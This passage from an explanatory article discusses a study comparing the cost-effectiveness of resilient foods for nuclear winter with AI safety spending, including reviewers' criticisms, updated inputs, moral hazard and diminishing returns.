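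Using Ord's figures for both risks reverses the comparison. With the other survey inputs unchanged and the smaller shortfalls left out, $80 million saves 0.006 points through foods and 0.026 through AI safety. People who accept Ord's estimates should therefore prefer to spend most of the money on AI safety, even if they agree that the foods would work.

### The evaluators' criticisms

In 2023 The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published three evaluations of the paper, with ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100 (Taylor 2023, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*).

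The lowest came from a specialist in cost-effectiveness. Bates (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, thought the paper by itself did not justify moving money from AI safety to resilient foods. His main objections were:

- **The alternative.** Foods could look good only because AI safety looked poor. Bates wanted to compare them with doing nothing new, which would also show whether they were worth funding at all.
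- **The survey.** Eight answers are very few, and two came from people with an interest in the result. Sandberg's version is effectively a survey of one person, who is also an author.
- **The cost.** Bates found it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could avert so much of the harm from a nuclear war. The plan also assumes that trucks, shops and food companies would still be working.
- **The market.** If resilient foods would be cheap enough to feed poor people when ordinary food was expensive, companies could profit from them and might develop them without charity.
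- **The pessimistic inputs.** The lowest yearly chance of nuclear war in the survey version's test was 0.0048%, but the true chance could be lower still.

Bates also criticised the decision not to discount future benefits, which economists usually discount. A discount rate would greatly reduce the value of protecting the distant future, but for both foods and AI safety. It therefore matters more for deciding whether either is worth the money than for deciding which is better.

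Hanea (2023), in *Evaluation 2*, was more favourable. She praised the discussion of uncertainty but noted that nobody had tested whether a differently structured model would give another answer. She also questioned the assumption that the nuclear and AI risks are independent. Janzwood (2023), in *Evaluation 3*, worried that officials might mistake the 84% for an experimental result. He considered the authors' conflict of interest common and adequately disclosed, though he was himself a friend of Sandberg, which he disclosed.

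In their reply, Denkenberger and colleagues accepted that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They pointed out that their estimate of nuclear risk was also low in one respect, because it left out deliberate attacks and wars involving China. Sandberg had not seen the survey inputs before choosing his own. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that the two risks could affect each other, for example if a nuclear war destroyed chip factories, but said that modelling this was beyond the scope of the paper. They said they wanted more money for resilient foods without taking it from AI safety.

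The concession on cost matters because the results depend directly on it. If the preparation cost ten times as much, the average advantage would fall from 20 times to 2 times in the survey version, and the average advantage of 10 times in Sandberg's version would disappear.

### How the result has changed since 2022

Shorter AI timelines weaken the case for resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues expect the preparation to lose its value once general AI arrives, because AI will either destroy humanity or provide much better protection. Ord's median date of 2038 for general AI leaves 12 years of use, compared with 20 in the survey version and 75 in Sandberg's.

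Growth in AI safety has the opposite effect. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, already twice the model's forecast of the field's size when dangerous AI arrives. Each new researcher adds proportionally less to a larger field.

The increased danger of nuclear war also strengthens the case for resilient foods, although nobody knows how much the yearly chance of war has risen. But there is evidence that a war might use fewer weapons than the largest simulations assume, which weakens the case because a smaller war would probably do less lasting damage.

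The next table shows how some of these changes affect the average advantage of foods over AI safety. The doublings of nuclear risk and cost are invented examples.

| Change | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 times | 10 times |
| AI arrives in 12 years | 12 times | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 safety researchers instead of 500 | 40 times | 20 times |
| Nuclear war is twice as likely | 28 times | 20 times |
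| Preparation costs twice as much | 10 times | 5 times |
| All four | 17 times | 3.2 times |

Sandberg's version changes most with the AI date because it relied on 75 years of benefits. The table leaves out some of the ways an early arrival of AI would affect AI safety work. New researchers would have less time to attract others, but donors would pay them for fewer years.

These changes don't clearly reverse the result, but they make it depend much more on when transformative AI arrives. Anyone who expects it within two or three years has little reason to prioritize food-supply preparations that take that long to finish, unless they think those preparations would also help people cope with an AI emergency.

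### The sister study on losing electricity and industry

Some disasters would stop the machines that modern farming needs without blocking sunlight. In *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) considered solar storms, cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons exploded at high altitude. Preparation would include shortwave radios with their own power, tested instructions for farming and treating water by hand, and government plans for getting people to food and shelter.

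This study also compares preparation with AI safety, but the result is less favourable to preparation. For the last dollar of a programme costing about $40 million, preparation has an 88% chance of being better in one version and a 50% chance in the other. For the first dollars, the chance is about 99% in both.

The 50% means that the two options are equally likely to do more good, but in that version AI safety does about 20 times as much good on average with the last dollar spent. Suppose one programme is certain to save one life and another has a 50% chance of saving 40. Each is equally likely to do better, but the second saves 20 lives on average. A donor who wants to do the most good on average should therefore look at the ratio of average benefits as well as the probability. Bates raised a related concern about the food study, that judging options by their probability of being better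 can favour one that is poor but very uncertain.

The comparison treats AI risk and industrial loss as separate, so it leaves out the lives that the same radios and instructions could save if governments cut the power to stop an AI system.

### Whether protection makes leaders less careful

A government that knows its people would have food after a nuclear war might be less afraid of starting one. This is a moral hazard, in which protection against its consequences encourages people to take a risk. A backup food supply could also weaken the case for disarmament, since fear of nuclear winter helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to reduce the Soviet arsenal.

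Denkenberger and colleagues use that history to estimate the size of the effect:

- Research on nuclear winter raised the expected deaths from a nuclear war from hundreds of millions to billions, or about tenfold.
- Arsenals shrank by about 20% while the Cold War was still under way. That reduced the potential damage by only about 10%, because the weapons removed would have hit less important targets.
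- A tenfold increase in expected harm therefore went with a 10% reduction in potential damage. They infer that an effective food backup would lose about 1% of its benefit to larger arsenals.

The survey version uses a loss of 4% to allow for error. Sandberg's uses 0.4%, partly because the Soviet Union also cut its arsenal for lack of money. A 4% loss would reduce the 1.5 points saved in nuclear wars to about 1.45, which hardly affects the comparison.

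This is weak evidence, because it comes from one period and one kind of decision. The number of warheads leaders build may be a poor guide to whether they would launch them in a crisis. Denkenberger and colleagues think leaders deciding whether to fight are unlikely to give much thought to hunger in countries not under attack.

A break-even calculation is more reassuring. Preparation that averts 30% of the long-term loss from a nuclear war would have to make war about 43% more likely before it did more harm than good to humanity's future. If it averts 20%, the threshold is 25%. For people alive today the threshold would be lower, since food can't save anyone from the explosions in an extra war.

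Moral hazard is a much smaller problem for natural disasters. Knowing that people have emergency food doesn't make a volcano more likely to erupt.

### Why diminishing returns can justify funding both

Even if AI is by far the more important risk, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that each doubling of spending does about the same amount of good, as Cotton-Barratt assumed for research. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

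Suppose each doubling of AI safety spending does 30 times as much good as each doubling of spending on foods. If AI safety has already received $3 billion and foods only $1 million, the next dollar does 100 times as much good if spent on foods. This advantage disappears once spending on foods reaches $100 million. The best division of total spending is therefore 30 to 1 in favour of AI safety.

The same reasoning applies to someone who accepts Ord's estimates. Under those estimates, the average dollar did more good in AI safety than in foods. But if only $1 million had gone to foods so far, they would still be the better choice until total spending on them reached about $4 million.

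Bates doubts that this pattern fits a new food. If it takes $86 million to develop one that works, a project that stops at $10 million may feed nobody. Denkenberger and colleagues reply that some useful steps are cheap, such as finding out which foods could feed the most people and planning how to produce them. Their argument is convincing for research and plans that governments could use straight away, but less convincing for an unfinished pilot plant.

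Diminishing returns also affect the choice between foods and preventing nuclear war. The US government alone planned to spend about $2 billion on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons in 2021. An extra $80 million would have increased that by 4% for one year. To match the survey version's estimate for foods, the extra money would have to avert 30% of the long-term loss from nuclear war over 20 years, which seems unlikely. But prevention would also save people in the cities that would otherwise be attacked. Private arms control groups, which have much smaller budgets and have lost their largest donor, might use extra money better than a large government programme.

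Preparing for food shortfalls may not have to compete with AI safety for money. An earlier study estimated that preparing for 10% shortfalls would save lives for $0.20 to $400 each, compared with $900 to $7,000 for recommended health charities. The first range is probably too optimistic because of the low cost estimates that Bates criticised. But even at ten times the cost, preparation could be good value for agencies that want to prevent hunger, whatever they think about extinction. Humanitarian aid was about $30 billion a year when the 2022 paper appeared, so $80 million would have been less than 0.3% of one year's spending.
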